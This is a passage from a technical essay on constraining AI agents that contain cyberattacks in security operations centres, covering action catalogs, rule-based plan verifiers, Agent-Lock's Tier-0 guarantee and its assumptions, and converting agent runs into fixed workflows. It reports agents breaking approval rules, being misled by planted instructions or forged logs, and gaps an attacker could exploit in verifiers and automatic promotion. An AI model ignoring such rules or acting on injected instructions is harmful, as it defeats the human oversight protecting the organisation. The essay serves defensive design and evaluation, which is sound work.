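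A list of approved actions doesn't limit how often the agent acts. In Clone Systems' exercise, 26 password-guessing alerts led to 36 requests to block the same address. The system has separate settings for frequency, including a waiting period for each combination of detection rule and target and a cap on the number of actions per cycle.

An agent may also repeat an action because the result of its first attempt was unclear. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes tool calls that time out after the action has already gone through, which an agent will repeat if it assumes they failed. The paper proposes checking whether the first attempt worked before retrying, and giving each request an identifier so that the receiving system can recognize a duplicate. Isolating FIN-22 twice does no harm, but resetting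 an administrator's password twice could lock out the person who has just received the first new password.

### Why limits on targets can matter more

The agent that could use five action types on 200 machines and accounts had a trillion possible four-step responses. If the SOC removes two action types, the number falls to

(3 × 200)^4 = 600^4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^11,

which is still 130 billion. If it keeps all five types but allows only three targets, the number falls to

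(5 × 3)^4 = 15^4 = 50,625.

A reviewer who spent one second on each of these sequences could read them all in about 14 hours. Even an agent with a single action type would have 200^4, or 1.6 billion, possible sequences if it could use that action on any of the 200 targets.

In the formula, halving the number of targets has the same effect as halving the number of actions. But there are far more targets to cut, because an organization has many more machines and accounts than ways of containing them.

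Because nobody can name the three targets before an attack, code has to take them from the alert. In the finance incident, they would be the workstation FIN-22, the account adm-07 and the outside address. Limited to these targets, the agent could still carry out all of response A, but it could not isolate the domain controller. Shortening the list of actions instead could easily block part of response A and still let the agent isolate the domain controller, for example by dropping "end sessions" but leaving "isolate a host" available for any machine.

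The drawback is that the agent can't follow the attacker to machines that aren't on the list. If adm-07 had also infected a second workstation, the agent would have to ask a person to add that workstation, and tracing an account across several machines is one of the main reasons to use an agent. A SOC could partly address this by having code add a workstation automatically once it has its own alert.

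The catalog could also name targets that are always off limits. Wazuh's *Blocking attacks with Active Response* describes a list of addresses that automated responses must never block. Its example log dates from 2016, so the practice predates language-model agents. Excluding 20 critical machines and accounts from the 200 leaves (5 × 180)^4, or about 660 billion sequences, which is only 34% fewer than before, but it removes many of the worst outcomes. The number of sequences shows how much there is to review, but it is a poor measure of how much damage the agent could do.

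An approved action can cause an outage if nothing limits its target. An employee at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare was handling a routine complaint about a phishing site on R2, the company's storage service. Instead of disabling one customer's storage, the employee disabled the gateway to R2 itself, and every R2 request failed for 59 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). No AI was involved, and a catalog that restricted only the type of action wouldn't have prevented the outage, because disabling a product was a normal response to abuse.

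Cloudflare's checks against accidentally blocking its own host names didn't cover the action that disabled products, so a target protected from blocking could still be disabled. Engineers found the cause after 28 minutes, but they couldn't use their administration tool to switch R2 back on because the tool itself depended on R2. Recovery took another 31 minutes. A SOC would have the same problem if its agent isolated the domain controller and engineers then couldn't log in to the console needed to reconnect it.

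Cloudflare has since blocked this action against its internal accounts, and it planned to require a second person's approval for unusual uses. It also began changing how it creates internal accounts, so that protection wouldn't depend on staff labeling each one correctly. An off-limits list for an agent likewise depends on an accurate inventory.

A correct target can still be too broad. In one PocketAgents trial, the same address received the attacker's traffic and legitimate monitoring data on different ports. The agent blocked only the attacker's port. Clone Systems' "block IP" intent takes only an address, so it would have cut off the monitoring too.

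### How much one action should cover

A catalog entry can be as small as one command or as large as a whole playbook. Suppose an agent may choose one of ten approved playbooks for each incident, and each playbook has up to 64 paths. The agent then has at most 640 paths, all of which people have reviewed. An entry like "run the phishing playbook" is predictable because its paths are fixed in advance, but this also makes it inflexible. If the agent discovers the open session on the domain controller, it can't act on the discovery unless one of the ten playbooks includes a step for it.

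*AgentSOC* uses small entries. Its five named building blocks are to revoke a session, restrict privileges, turn on multi-factor authentication, quarantine access, or only monitor. The software ranks possible actions with the formula

score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact,

where an organization can adjust the weights. In a demonstration, an attacker used a finance analyst's stolen password and moved toward a database server. Isolating the analyst's workstation scored 0.599, disabling the account 0.498 and monitoring 0.105.

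The formula makes the ranking easy to explain and repeat as long as its inputs stay the same, but those inputs came from simplified estimates. If the estimated impact of isolating the workstation rose from 0.15 to 0.49, disabling the account would rank first. The formula also scores each action separately. The demonstration ended by recommending isolation of the workstation, which would have left the stolen password usable from any other machine. The full design can combine actions into a workflow, but the prototype ran only in dry-run mode, on a made-up network of 50 nodes.

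Neither "isolate host" nor "disable user" appears by name among the five building blocks. The five may be only examples, or "quarantine access" may cover isolation. In a production catalog, a reviewer who approved the five names wouldn't know whether the agent could disconnect a machine.

Palo Alto Networks lets customers mix actions of different sizes, so one action can wrap a command, a script, an AI prompt or a complete playbook. Its product lead calls this "playbooks as the hands, agents as the brain". This approach keeps more of what a SOC has already tested than AgentSOC's building blocks do, but it also keeps any flaws in the old automations, including branches hidden from the agent.

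Research on general-purpose agents gives some support for including both basic tools and larger bundled skills in the catalog. *CIPO* (2026), which trains agents to choose between the two, examined situations where either was possible. The bundled skill was better in 37% of them and the basic tool in 21%, with little difference in the rest.

*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides et al., 2026) gave nine small models the same functions for controlling simulated devices, divided into different numbers of tools.

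| Tools offered | Tasks completed | Arguments correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10, one per operation | 42% | 20% |
| 4, one per kind of task | 49% | 40% |
| 2, one to read and one to change | 42% | 38% |
| 1 for everything | 36% | 26% |

Four medium-sized tools worked best. When given only one tool, the models didn't use it in 28% of runs. They usually found the right tool but filled in its arguments badly. The largest model had about 21 billion parameters, so a SOC shouldn't expect similar error rates from a leading commercial model. Still, the argument errors fit the case for limiting the agent's targets, because in containment the arguments are the machines and accounts it shuts off.

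A single badly designed catalog entry can let the agent take actions that nobody approved. Clone Systems' custom script is safe if the template lets the agent fill in only something like a host name. If a template accepted the text of a script as its argument, the agent could do anything that the checks on the finished command failed to catch.

Catalogs also tend to grow. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage actions* lists more than 50 ready-made actions, and customers can register their own scripts, commands and AI prompts. An action that wraps an AI prompt runs its own language model, so its result may vary even though its name is fixed. The company marks ready-made actions that change real systems as sensitive, so a person must approve them, but a customer with the right permissions can remove the mark. Customers decide whether to mark their custom actions as sensitive.

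A catalog that a change board approves in January could be quite different by March, even with the same model and prompt. The SOC should review new entries and the removal of approval marks the same way it reviews a new playbook. If a reviewer who is given an entry and a sample argument can't say what command will run, the entry is too open to approve.

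## Checking the whole plan against rules before it runs

A catalog doesn't catch missing steps or steps in the wrong order, such as restoring an infected server before anyone has copied the evidence from it. A plan verifier, which is ordinary rule-based code, checks a proposed action path for these faults before any of it runs.

SOCpilot, which Barbieri and colleagues tested on real incidents, is the clearest example from incident response. A language model reads an incident and proposes a list of actions from a catalog of five: collect forensic evidence, isolate a host, reset administrator credentials, block an outside address, and restore a host. The model can't carry out any of these actions itself. Code checks and repairs the list, then passes it to an analyst.

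### Three kinds of rule

SOCpilot's four rules are of three kinds:

- A mandatory rule requires an action when the evidence matches a pattern. The only one in the study requires containment when a logged command contains text typical of a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the machine.
- An order rule forbids an action until another one has happened. Here, evidence collection must come before restoring a host.
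- An approval rule forbids an action unless the incident record shows that somebody approved it. The study has one for restoring a host and one for isolating a host.

The verifier applies the rules in that order. It adds a missing mandatory action, inserts a missing prerequisite before the action that needs it, and deletes any action that lacks required approval. It also records each repair and the rule behind it.

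Suppose the model proposes a plan with a single step, "restore host".

1. The evidence contains no reverse shell, so the mandatory rule doesn't apply.
2. Nothing in the plan collects evidence before the restoration, so the code inserts "collect forensics" in front of it.
3. The record shows no approval for the restoration, so the code deletes "restore host".

The analyst receives a plan whose only step is "collect forensics", along with a record of two violations. The plan now complies with every rule, but it doesn't contain the attack or repair the machine.

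Rules can also cancel each other out. The mandatory rule requires isolating a host, which is also one of the two actions that need approval. As the paper describes the passes, in an incident with a reverse shell and no recorded approval, the first pass would add the isolation and the third would delete it. This never happened in the study because no incident matched the reverse-shell pattern. SOCpilot has another mode that would suit this case much better, because it holds unapproved actions for a person instead of deleting them.

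An order rule would also improve response A to the finance incident. The response ends adm-07's sessions before it disables the account, and a verifier with a rule that puts "disable account" first could swap the two steps.

### Policy text in the prompt

The 200 test incidents were closed cases from one financial-sector SOC, and about three quarters were malware or general suspicious activity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each drafted two plans per incident, for a total of 800. One plan came from a prompt that left out the rules, and the other came from a prompt with a line explaining each rule. Both prompts listed the five actions and marked the ones that need approval.

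No plan contained an action from outside the catalog, but many broke a rule.

| Model and prompt | Plans that broke a rule | Restorations removed | Isolations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no policy text | 36% | 65 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, policy text | 87% | 173 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, no policy text | 54% | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, policy text | 47% | 89 | 9 |

Telling Claude the rules more than doubled the share of its plans that broke them, while GPT-5.2's share fell slightly. Almost all of the change was in plans' use of restoration. The researchers didn't test why, but two of the four rules mention restoring a host, which may have made restoration look like a normal part of the response.

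The models may also have left approval to the analyst reading the plan. They could answer only with a list of action names, so they couldn't write "restore the host once the manager agrees". The 87% violation rate mostly means that Claude repeatedly recommended a restoration to a person who could have refused it, which is less reckless than the rate makes it sound.

Both models have since had successors, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Other work supports the more general finding that policy text in a prompt doesn't ensure compliance. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on retail and airline customer service. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. Code that checked each tool call raised both to 100%. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual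 paper without experiments, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) give the likely reason, which is that a prompt changes how probable each path is but can't prevent any of them.

### Why removing 466 actions cost nothing

The verifier changed 56% of the plans and removed 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations). Only the approval rules fired. Barbieri and colleagues report that the removals didn't reduce recall, the share of the analysts' steps that also appear in the model's plan. The design of the experiment guaranteed this result, so it doesn't show that rules make plans safer without making them less useful.

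None of the analysts' plans contains a restoration, so deleting one can't lower recall. Deleting the isolations that the verifier rejected can't lower it either. The analysts' records contain 191 isolations, apparently one each in 191 incidents, and the verifier accepted the models' isolations in those incidents. The 35 it removed match the 35 that only the models had proposed. Deleting steps that the analysts hadn't taken also raised precision, the share of the model's steps that the analyst also took, from 67% to 93% for Claude with policy text.

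The analysts' 0% violation rate is weaker evidence than it seems. The published data include no approval logs. The researchers used a mapping that translates each task in the case records into a catalog action, and inferred from it that the isolations had approval. The analysts may well have asked permission every time, but the data would look the same if one of them had isolated a server without asking. Because approval was inferred, and there were no restorations in the analysts' plans and no reverse shells in the evidence, they could not have been recorded as breaking any of the four rules.

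The restorations may not have been mistakes. Another team at this company may restore machines and record the work elsewhere, in which case the analysts' plans would not include it.

In a live incident, a SOC using the verifier would have no analyst's plan to infer approval from. By the paper's counts, the models proposed about 756 isolations, and the verifier let about 721 through. Without inferred approvals, the verifier would have to delete or hold all 756. Including the restorations, that would mean about 1.5 approval requests per plan, unless a standing authorization counts as approval for some of them.

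The most worrying disagreement between models and analysts was over credential resets. The models left out about two thirds of the resets that the analysts had carried out (515 of 764). If an attacker has stolen an administrator's password, resetting it may be the most important step in the plan. The verifier didn't add any resets because no rule mentioned them.

Barbieri and colleagues also tried a larger set of 18 candidate rules on the same incidents, and 17 of them applied at least once. This exercised the code for adding, reordering and holding actions, but it didn't test whether the repaired plans would have worked better.

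### Plans that change as the agent works

SOCpilot checks a finished list of actions, but a response agent often doesn't have one. It may decide to disable adm-07 only after a lookup shows the session on the domain controller. A verifier can instead check a plan with branches, or check each action against what the agent has already done.

In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a plan with branches in a small programming language. Before any tool runs, an automated prover checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every branch obeys the rules. In one example, an airline agent plans to cancel a reservation if the customer booked it less than 24 hours ago and to refuse otherwise. The prover rejects the plan because the plan never checks whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. The model then gets the error and tries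 again, up to eight times. For the finance workstation, a plan might page the administrator if adm-07 has a session on the domain controller and disable the account if it doesn't. The prover would check both branches before the agent looked up any sessions.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use the other method. Their rules describe permitted sequences, such as reading the inbox and then sending one email, and code refuses any call that doesn't continue a permitted sequence. They compared these rules with a plain list of permitted tools, which is close to an action catalog, by checking whether an attacker who fully controlled the agent could still reach a goal. On short tasks, 93% to 95% of attacks were impossible under the sequence rules and 83% to 87% under the tool list. On long tasks, where the attacker could use the same tools as the task itself, the figures were 65%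 and 32% in the largest test.

That is good evidence that sequence rules add protection that a catalog lacks. But Sapien has a language model write new rules for each task, based on a request that the attacker can't alter. The equivalent request in a SOC is an alert, which often contains text from the attacker. A SOC would be safer with rules that its own staff wrote beforehand.

Checking one call at a time also can't ensure that the agent takes a required later step. Suppose a rule says that an agent must notify a machine's owner after isolating it. When the agent requests the isolation, the notification isn't due yet, so the check allows the call. The agent may then stop without notifying the owner. Checking the whole plan catches the omission before the agent isolates the machine.

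The agent may not follow the plan it submitted, though. He and colleagues tested models on 50 airline tasks, first with unchecked plans, then with plan verification, and finally with an added check on every call. Plan verification alone reduced violations from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the check on every call brought both to zero, partly because the same rules defined the violations and blocked them. A SOC would need both checks. The check on every call also uses newer information, which matters if the attacker has opened another session since the agent wrote its plan.

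Blocking an action is only useful if the agent then finds an acceptable one. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) found that agents built on two small open models recovered from a blocked action in at most 21% of cases, and in almost none of the complex retail tasks. Kamath and colleagues had better results with stronger models. Enforcement raised the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed within the rules from 71.8% to 75.2%. As with a malformed report, the code should page someone if the agent doesn't submit an acceptable alternative within a short time.

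### Agent-Lock

SOCpilot's rules depend mainly on the names of actions, but whether it is safe to isolate a host also depends on which host it is, what work is under way and what the agent has just done. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* adds this information to the rules with Agent-Lock, a system from February 2026.

The agent submits each action as a form with the action type, target, supporting evidence and a plan for reversing it. Code compares the form with the organization's records and returns one of three verdicts: allow, block or escalate to a person. The code uses these records:

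- **Asset tiers.** The inventory gives every machine a tier from 0 to 3. Tier 0 is for machines that everything else depends on, such as domain controllers, and the code blocks disruptive actions against them.
- **Change tickets.** A ticket shows who approved which work, on which systems and when. Without it, an agent might notice heavy processor use during planned maintenance and kill a backup that it has mistaken for an attack.
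- **Limits over time.** If the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds, the code escalates to a person.
- **Reachability.** A map of the network shows which connections the SOC needs to reach its log collectors, its EDR management server and the login system. The code blocks any sequence of actions that would cut one of them off.

Reachability rules catch accidents that tier rules miss. For example, an agent might block an address range that contains no Tier-0 machine but carries the only connection to the EDR server. The SOC then couldn't reverse its isolations, much as Cloudflare's engineers couldn't use a recovery tool that depended on the service they had switched off.

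An agent can stay within the published time limit while taking one medium-risk action every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour. Addington's design also allows quotas for individual machines and accounts, but a SOC would want a limit per incident as well.

Agent-Lock also gives each source of evidence a trust rating. Anyone can write anything in the field that identifies a browser, so that field has a low rating and can't justify a disruptive action. A source's rating falls when its evidence turns out to be wrong.

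### The Tier-0 guarantee

Addington proves that no action Agent-Lock executes can disrupt a Tier-0 asset, even if an attacker has manipulated one of the log records behind the decision. The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. The inventory labels every Tier-0 asset correctly. Machines missing from the inventory count as Tier 0.
2. The response tools do exactly what the code expects, with no side effects.
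3. The attacker can manipulate at most one log record per decision, and can't change the inventory or Agent-Lock's code.

The rule depends only on the type of action and the tier of its target. A forged log record can change what the agent requests, but it can't change the target's tier, so the code still blocks the request. The same should hold for any number of forged records, because the rule doesn't use the logs.

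The second assumption is demanding because the rule blocks only actions that target a Tier-0 machine, while the guarantee covers any action that disrupts one. An agent could disrupt the domain controller without targeting it, for example by disabling an account that one of its services needs. Reachability rules are meant to cover some of these cases, but the proof doesn't depend on them or show that they work.

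The guarantee also depends on which actions count as disruptive. The theorem's examples are isolating a host, shutting it down, revoking a user and changing access rules. The sample code in the appendix covers only the first two, so a SOC that copied it would get less protection than the theorem describes.

A rule that protects the domain controller from the agent also prevents the agent from isolating it when an attacker has taken it over. That is probably the right choice, but somebody needs to know about the request. In the published algorithm, "block" returns an error to the agent and writes a log entry, and only "escalate" pages a person. If an attacker had control of DC-01, the agent's correct request to isolate it might go unread until morning. Returning "escalate" for Tier-0 requests would still prevent the agent from acting alone, and it would page an engineer.

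The rule for unknown machines has a similar side effect. It protects a new server that is not yet in the inventory, but it also protects an unregistered laptop that an attacker has plugged into the office network.

### Results on 50 synthetic cases

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 invented incidents, made from public data on network attacks and presented as SOC alerts. A GPT-4 agent handled each one five times. The table compares the agent alone, the agent with a check on the format of its requests, and the agent with Agent-Lock.

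| Measure | Agent alone | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action against a real threat (20 cases) | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Harmful or incorrect action on unusual but harmless behavior (15 cases) | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Harmful or incorrect action after planted instructions or forged logs (15 cases) | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock wrongly blocked 6% of valid actions. It added an average of 54 milliseconds to each decision, which is negligible next to the seconds the model takes.

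Zero violations is a good result, but the test was small. By the same arithmetic as for audit samples, 30 clean cases can only support an upper limit of about 9.5% on the true violation rate, and running each case five times doesn't lower that limit much. The 6% error rate may also be more disruptive than it seems, because in a SOC with 100 genuine containment actions a month, about six would fail until a person stepped in.

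Much of the protection against planted instructions seems to have come from the trust ratings. With that check switched off, 8 of the 10 planted instructions succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the 22% violation rate for an agent with no protection. Addington doesn't explain the difference, but may have counted every case in which at least one run failed.

These experiments tested only the checks on single plans. Addington leaves tests of long action sequences and outdated inventory data to future work, so there are no results for the time limits or reachability rules, the parts of Agent-Lock that go furthest beyond a catalog.

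Some evidence on limits over time comes from programs that are not language models. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, trained them by trial and error to defend a simulated network. Restoring a machine took it offline, and the limit was 50 restorations per simulated attack. Programs that learned only to stop the attacker averaged between 311 and 430 restorations and broke the limit in every attack. One that also learned to respect the limit, with code screening its actions, averaged 15.5 and broke it in 0.3% of attacks.

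A language model may not be so quick to take machines offline, since it wasn't rewarded for doing so in training. But Agent-Lock needs a test like Silva's, with long incidents, a running count of disruptive actions, and a comparison of results with and without the limits.

### What the rules make predictable

SOCpilot's catalog is small enough to count the plans that its rules permit. If a plan uses each of the five actions at most once, there are 326 possible plans, including the empty one. Suppose that the record approves isolation but not restoration, and that there is no reverse shell. Four actions are then available, and the number of permitted plans with zero, one, two, three and four steps is

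1 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 65.

A manager can say in advance that none of the 65 plans restores a host, and an auditor can test the code that enforces this, but neither can say which plan the model will choose. One of the 65 is the empty plan, which does nothing about the attack. The count would be much larger if SOCpilot's plans named their targets.

Tiffany and colleagues describe the same limit in Sapien, whose policies don't determine which of the permitted paths an agent takes. In the finance incident, a SOC could write rules that protect the domain controller, require approval for actions on administrator accounts, and require the agent to disable an account before ending its sessions. Response B would pass these rules unchanged, and response A would pass with two steps swapped and an engineer's approval. The rules would reliably prevent the agent from isolating DC-01. But they wouldn't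 determine whether adm-07 stays enabled overnight, which would still depend on the model's choice and on whether the engineer wakes up.

### Outdated records and missing rules

Predictions about forbidden outcomes are only as reliable as the records the rules use. Agent-Lock copies the inventory once an hour and then stores each machine's tier for up to 60 minutes, so a tier can be almost two hours out of date. If an engineer turns an ordinary server into a domain controller at nine o'clock, Agent-Lock might let an agent isolate it at half past ten. The rule for unknown machines doesn't prevent this, because the inventory lists the machine under its old tier. The tier stays out of date even longer if the engineer forgets to update the inventory. Looking up the tier directly in the inventory before every isolation or shutdown would remove the delay in copying, but the tier would still be wrong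 if the engineer hadn't updated it.

Someone also has to think of a forbidden outcome before they can write a rule against it. Addington acknowledges that a missing rule leaves a gap, and proposes that language models suggest new rules from past incidents for people to review. That review would take a lot of work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified writing correct formal rules as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

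Rules that models write may also be too strict. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an agent had completed a task. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In the records the researchers analyzed, most of the wrongly rejected solutions came from programs that rejected everything. Such a rule would pass a test made up only of bad plans, then block containment during a real attack. Reviewers should therefore also test each new rule on good plans, including more than one good response to the same incident.

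Addington recommends managing rules the way a SOC manages playbooks. Someone proposes a change, a colleague reviews and approves it, and the team replays old incidents before releasing it as a new version. Emergency rules expire automatically and get a review afterwards. Every decision log includes the version of the rules in force. The log should also include the tier and ticket that the code found, because the right version of a rule can still allow the wrong action if the inventory is out of date.

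Barbieri and colleagues treat any change to the rules, catalog, prompt or model as the start of a new evaluation. Otherwise, a SOC could halve its measured violation rate by deleting a rule.

The verifier can also have bugs. In October 2021, a maintenance command meant to measure the capacity of Facebook's internal network disconnected all of the company's data centers from it. Facebook (2021) explained that a bug in its tool for auditing such commands let this one through. A SOC can guard against this by sending its verifier a few forbidden plans after every update, with the response tools disconnected. If the verifier allows "isolate DC-01", the engineers can fix the bug before an agent makes the same request.

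## Turning repeated agent responses into fixed workflows

A plan verifier has to check an agent's plan every time, even if the agent has handled the same kind of incident 50 times. A SOC could instead let the agent work out a response to a new kind of incident, then turn the steps that keep working into ordinary code. People can read and test that code like any other playbook, and the agent handles only incidents that no playbook covers.

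Arun Malik of Microsoft Azure Networking describes a working system of this kind in *Progressive Crystallization*. The system resolves tens of thousands of incidents a month on a large cloud network, all of them technical faults rather than attacks.

### Promotion and demotion

The system has three types of playbook.

| Type | What chooses the steps | Tokens per run | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
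| Agent-led | The agent, within a bounded scope; a person approves changes | 10,000–50,000 | About 50% |
| Hybrid | Code; a model only interprets, classifies or summarizes | 1,000–5,000 | About 90% |
| Deterministic | Code | 0 | 100% |

Every new kind of incident starts as agent-led. After a successful resolution, software extracts a reusable template from the log:

1. It lists the tool calls in order.
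2. It finds the conditions that made the agent take one branch or another.
3. It works out each step's inputs and outputs, and which steps depend on which.
4. It replaces details such as device names and times with variables.
5. It marks the points where a person gave approval as approval gates.

By default, a template becomes a hybrid playbook after at least 10 successful runs with no safety violations, if at least 90% of runs used the same sequence of actions. It must also pass tests that the software generates from past successes, and no person may have overridden it recently. To become deterministic, it needs at least 50 successful hybrid runs in which the model's classifications were at least 99% consistent. An ordinary rule must also cover every input variation seen so far, the full set of tests must pass without the model, and a person must review the code.

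By the same calculation as for audit samples, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% after ten clean runs and 6% after 50. That evidence may be acceptable for restarting a network device, but it is weak support for isolating servers automatically.

The criteria require a person to review the logic only at the second promotion, but the first, from agent-led to hybrid runs, changes the main limit on damage. Malik lists that limit as human approval in agent-led runs and as checks on the format of each action in hybrid ones. It's unclear how many approval gates remain after the first promotion. A request to isolate the domain controller would pass a format check, so a SOC should review both promotions as changes to production.

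If a playbook fails, violates a safety rule or stops passing its tests, the system automatically demotes it to a type that relies more on the model. In one case, a deterministic playbook could no longer parse a command's output after a firmware update changed its format. The system demoted the playbook to hybrid, the model handled the new format, and the playbook became deterministic again after a series of clean runs. A SOC's change board would have to approve such demotions in advance, because each one puts a model back into a workflow that the board had approved as code.

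### Eight months of results

At launch, the agent led essentially every run. Eight months later, about 45% of runs were deterministic, 30% were hybrid and 25% were agent-led. The agent's cost per incident had fallen by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled.

The shift between types is enough to explain the saving. Using the middle of each token range, an average incident would have taken 30,000 tokens at launch. After eight months it would have taken

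0.45 × 0 + 0.30 × 3,000 + 0.25 × 30,000 = 8,400 tokens,

which is 72% less.

It's harder to tell whether the system also handled incidents better. Malik reports that it resolves more than 90% of common incident categories without human help, and that fewer than 5% of its repairs were false positives, none of which customers noticed. But nobody ran the agent alone on a comparable set of incidents, so better models or a growing share of easy incidents could explain part of the improvement. The results also come from only one organization. In a SOC, the same false-positive rate would mean up to five wrong isolations in every hundred.

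The reproducibility figures are approximate, and the paper doesn't explain how Malik measured them. If an agent used its most common sequence in only half its runs, it would have about a 1% chance of using that sequence in at least nine out of ten runs. The incidents that reached the threshold were therefore probably ones that the agent already handled much more consistently than average. Automating those incidents is sensible, but the method removes less unpredictability than the jump from 50% to 100% suggests.

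### What a log of successful runs leaves open

An agent's log mixes necessary steps with retries and dead ends. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) examined logs of 56 recurring tasks in everyday apps, such as requesting a payment. In the median task, 51% of the calls were exact repeats or lookups of how a tool works.

Their compiler makes a step wait for an earlier one only if the later step uses a value that could not have come from anywhere else. On a set of travel-planning dialogues, a simplified version of this rule identified dependencies with 93% precision and 94% recall. Precision was only 58% when every step was assumed to depend on the previous one.

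In containment, though, order can matter even when no value passes between the steps. Disabling adm-07 and ending its sessions both use the account's name, but neither uses the other's result. The compiler would therefore not set an order for them, and a person would have to add a rule to disable the account first.

The choice of target can also be ambiguous. Suppose that in all ten runs used to justify a promotion, the account was logged in only to the machine in the alert. The rules "isolate the machine in the alert" and "isolate every machine where the account is logged in" would both fit the logs and pass every test built from those runs. In the finance incident, the first rule would isolate FIN-22, while the second would also isolate the domain controller.

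El Yadouni and Li's compiler does not produce a workflow when the logs leave an irreversible action ambiguous. It produced none for a task that changed a music playlist, because the logs didn't show whether the agent had added or removed songs.

For payment requests, it reduced 34 calls across three runs to 11. The researchers then tested each run using only the methods the other two had used to find the recipient. Two of the three tests succeeded completely. In the third, neither of the other runs had used the needed method, so the workflow escalated without sending a request. A SOC would want a containment workflow to escalate in the same way. But the researchers compiled only these two tasks and wrote part of the test program by hand.

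### When an attacker is involved

*Progressive Crystallization* doesn't discuss attackers, who would make it much harder to recognize success. A network engineer can usually confirm a repair by checking that traffic flows again, but a SOC can close an incident while the attacker still has another account, and may not find out for months. Ten runs counted as successful may therefore include several failures.

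The failure after the firmware update was easy to detect because the playbook stopped working. If attackers start keeping a second session open, a workflow that isolates one machine will still finish without an error and pass its tests, which come from older incidents. A SOC would need other reasons to demote a workflow, such as the same account appearing in a new alert within two weeks. It could also have analysts reinvestigate a random sample of incidents that fixed workflows had closed.

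A SOC should count separate attacks rather than runs, because runs from the same phishing campaign aren't independent. Audit samples can have the same problem.

Rare, severe incidents may never occur often enough to qualify. A SOC that sees two attempts a year to take over a domain controller would need five years to collect ten runs and another 25 years to collect the next 50. The method would make responses to routine incidents predictable but leave the most damaging incidents to the agent. Requiring human approval for those is reasonable, but the SOC shouldn't wait for the agent to establish a pattern when it can write a playbook by hand and rehearse it.

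Attackers can also learn a fixed response. If a certain alert always disables the account involved, an attacker could trigger it on purpose to lock out the administrator. Hand-written playbooks have this weakness too, but automatic promotion adds another. An attacker could keep triggering the same harmless-looking alert until it had been dismissed ten or more times and the software made dismissing it a rule. Nobody seems to have tested this attack, but it is a good reason to require human review before the software promotes any decision to ignore an alert.

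On the other hand, deterministic code can't follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a log. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for workflows that a model writes once and that run without it afterwards. Before deployment, the paper's software checks the code for security flaws and syntax errors, runs it on test data, and compares the results with known answers. On one set of structured tasks, generating the code used fewer tokens in total than calling a model each time after about 17 uses. A SOC could therefore save money by converting a workflow long before it had 60 successful runs, but it should resist doing so. The scan for unsafe code was 87.5% accurate, and all of its errors were unsafe code that it failed to flag.

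### Letting a model choose the playbook

A SOC can also keep its written playbooks and use a model only to choose among them. *IC-SECURE* (2023) explains that most SOAR systems match playbooks to alerts with rules that ignore the alert's context. For example, Amouyal and colleagues' fixed baseline ran a phishing investigation on an employee who was emailing files out. A model could read the alert and choose the data theft playbook instead.

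In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) used an agent to resolve faults in cloud software. Each time the agent resolved a fault, it wrote a playbook and a detector, a small program that recognizes the fault's symptoms. The researchers then compared three ways of choosing playbooks, using 30 incidents with known faults and 30 with new ones.

| Method | Precision, known faults | Recall, known faults | New faults wrongly matched to a playbook | Median time |
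|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model examines the system and the playbooks | 0.53 | 0.77 | 17% | 483 seconds |
| Detector code | 0.48 | 0.73 | 30% | 11 seconds |
| Text similarity | 0.08 | 0.40 | 100% | 64 seconds |

The model was slightly more accurate than the detectors but took eight minutes. Precision was low for every method, partly because faults with different causes can produce the same symptoms. In this system, a bad match did little harm because an agent checked each suggested playbook against the live system before using it. A SOC that ran the chosen playbook immediately would lose that protection, so it would need to let the model return "none of these" and page someone when that happened.

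Li and colleagues also keep rarely used playbooks, because responses to once-a-year faults would be the hardest for the agent to work out from scratch. The same policy would suit a SOC's playbook for a domain takeover.

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which rules choose the playbook and a model only explains the alert. Ten invented alerts were run three times each. Analysis from rules and prepared notes met all the automatic criteria in 30 of 30 runs. Adding a model reduced this to 18 of 30 and took an extra 38 seconds on average. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the rules already covered every type of alert, so the result is weak evidence of how a leading model would handle an unfamiliar alert. It does support using rules for familiar alerts and calling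 a model only when no rule fits.

### Letting a program control the steps

In the third arrangement, a program runs the steps and calls a model only when it needs a judgment, as in a hybrid playbook. People can write such a program from the start, without first having an agent work out the steps. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a model shouldn't control loops and branches, because each choice it makes could be wrong. A model that gets each choice right 99% of the time gets 50 in a row right only about 61% of the time. They concede that a model may be the better controller for exploratory work with no known structure. Investigating a new kind of attack fits that description.

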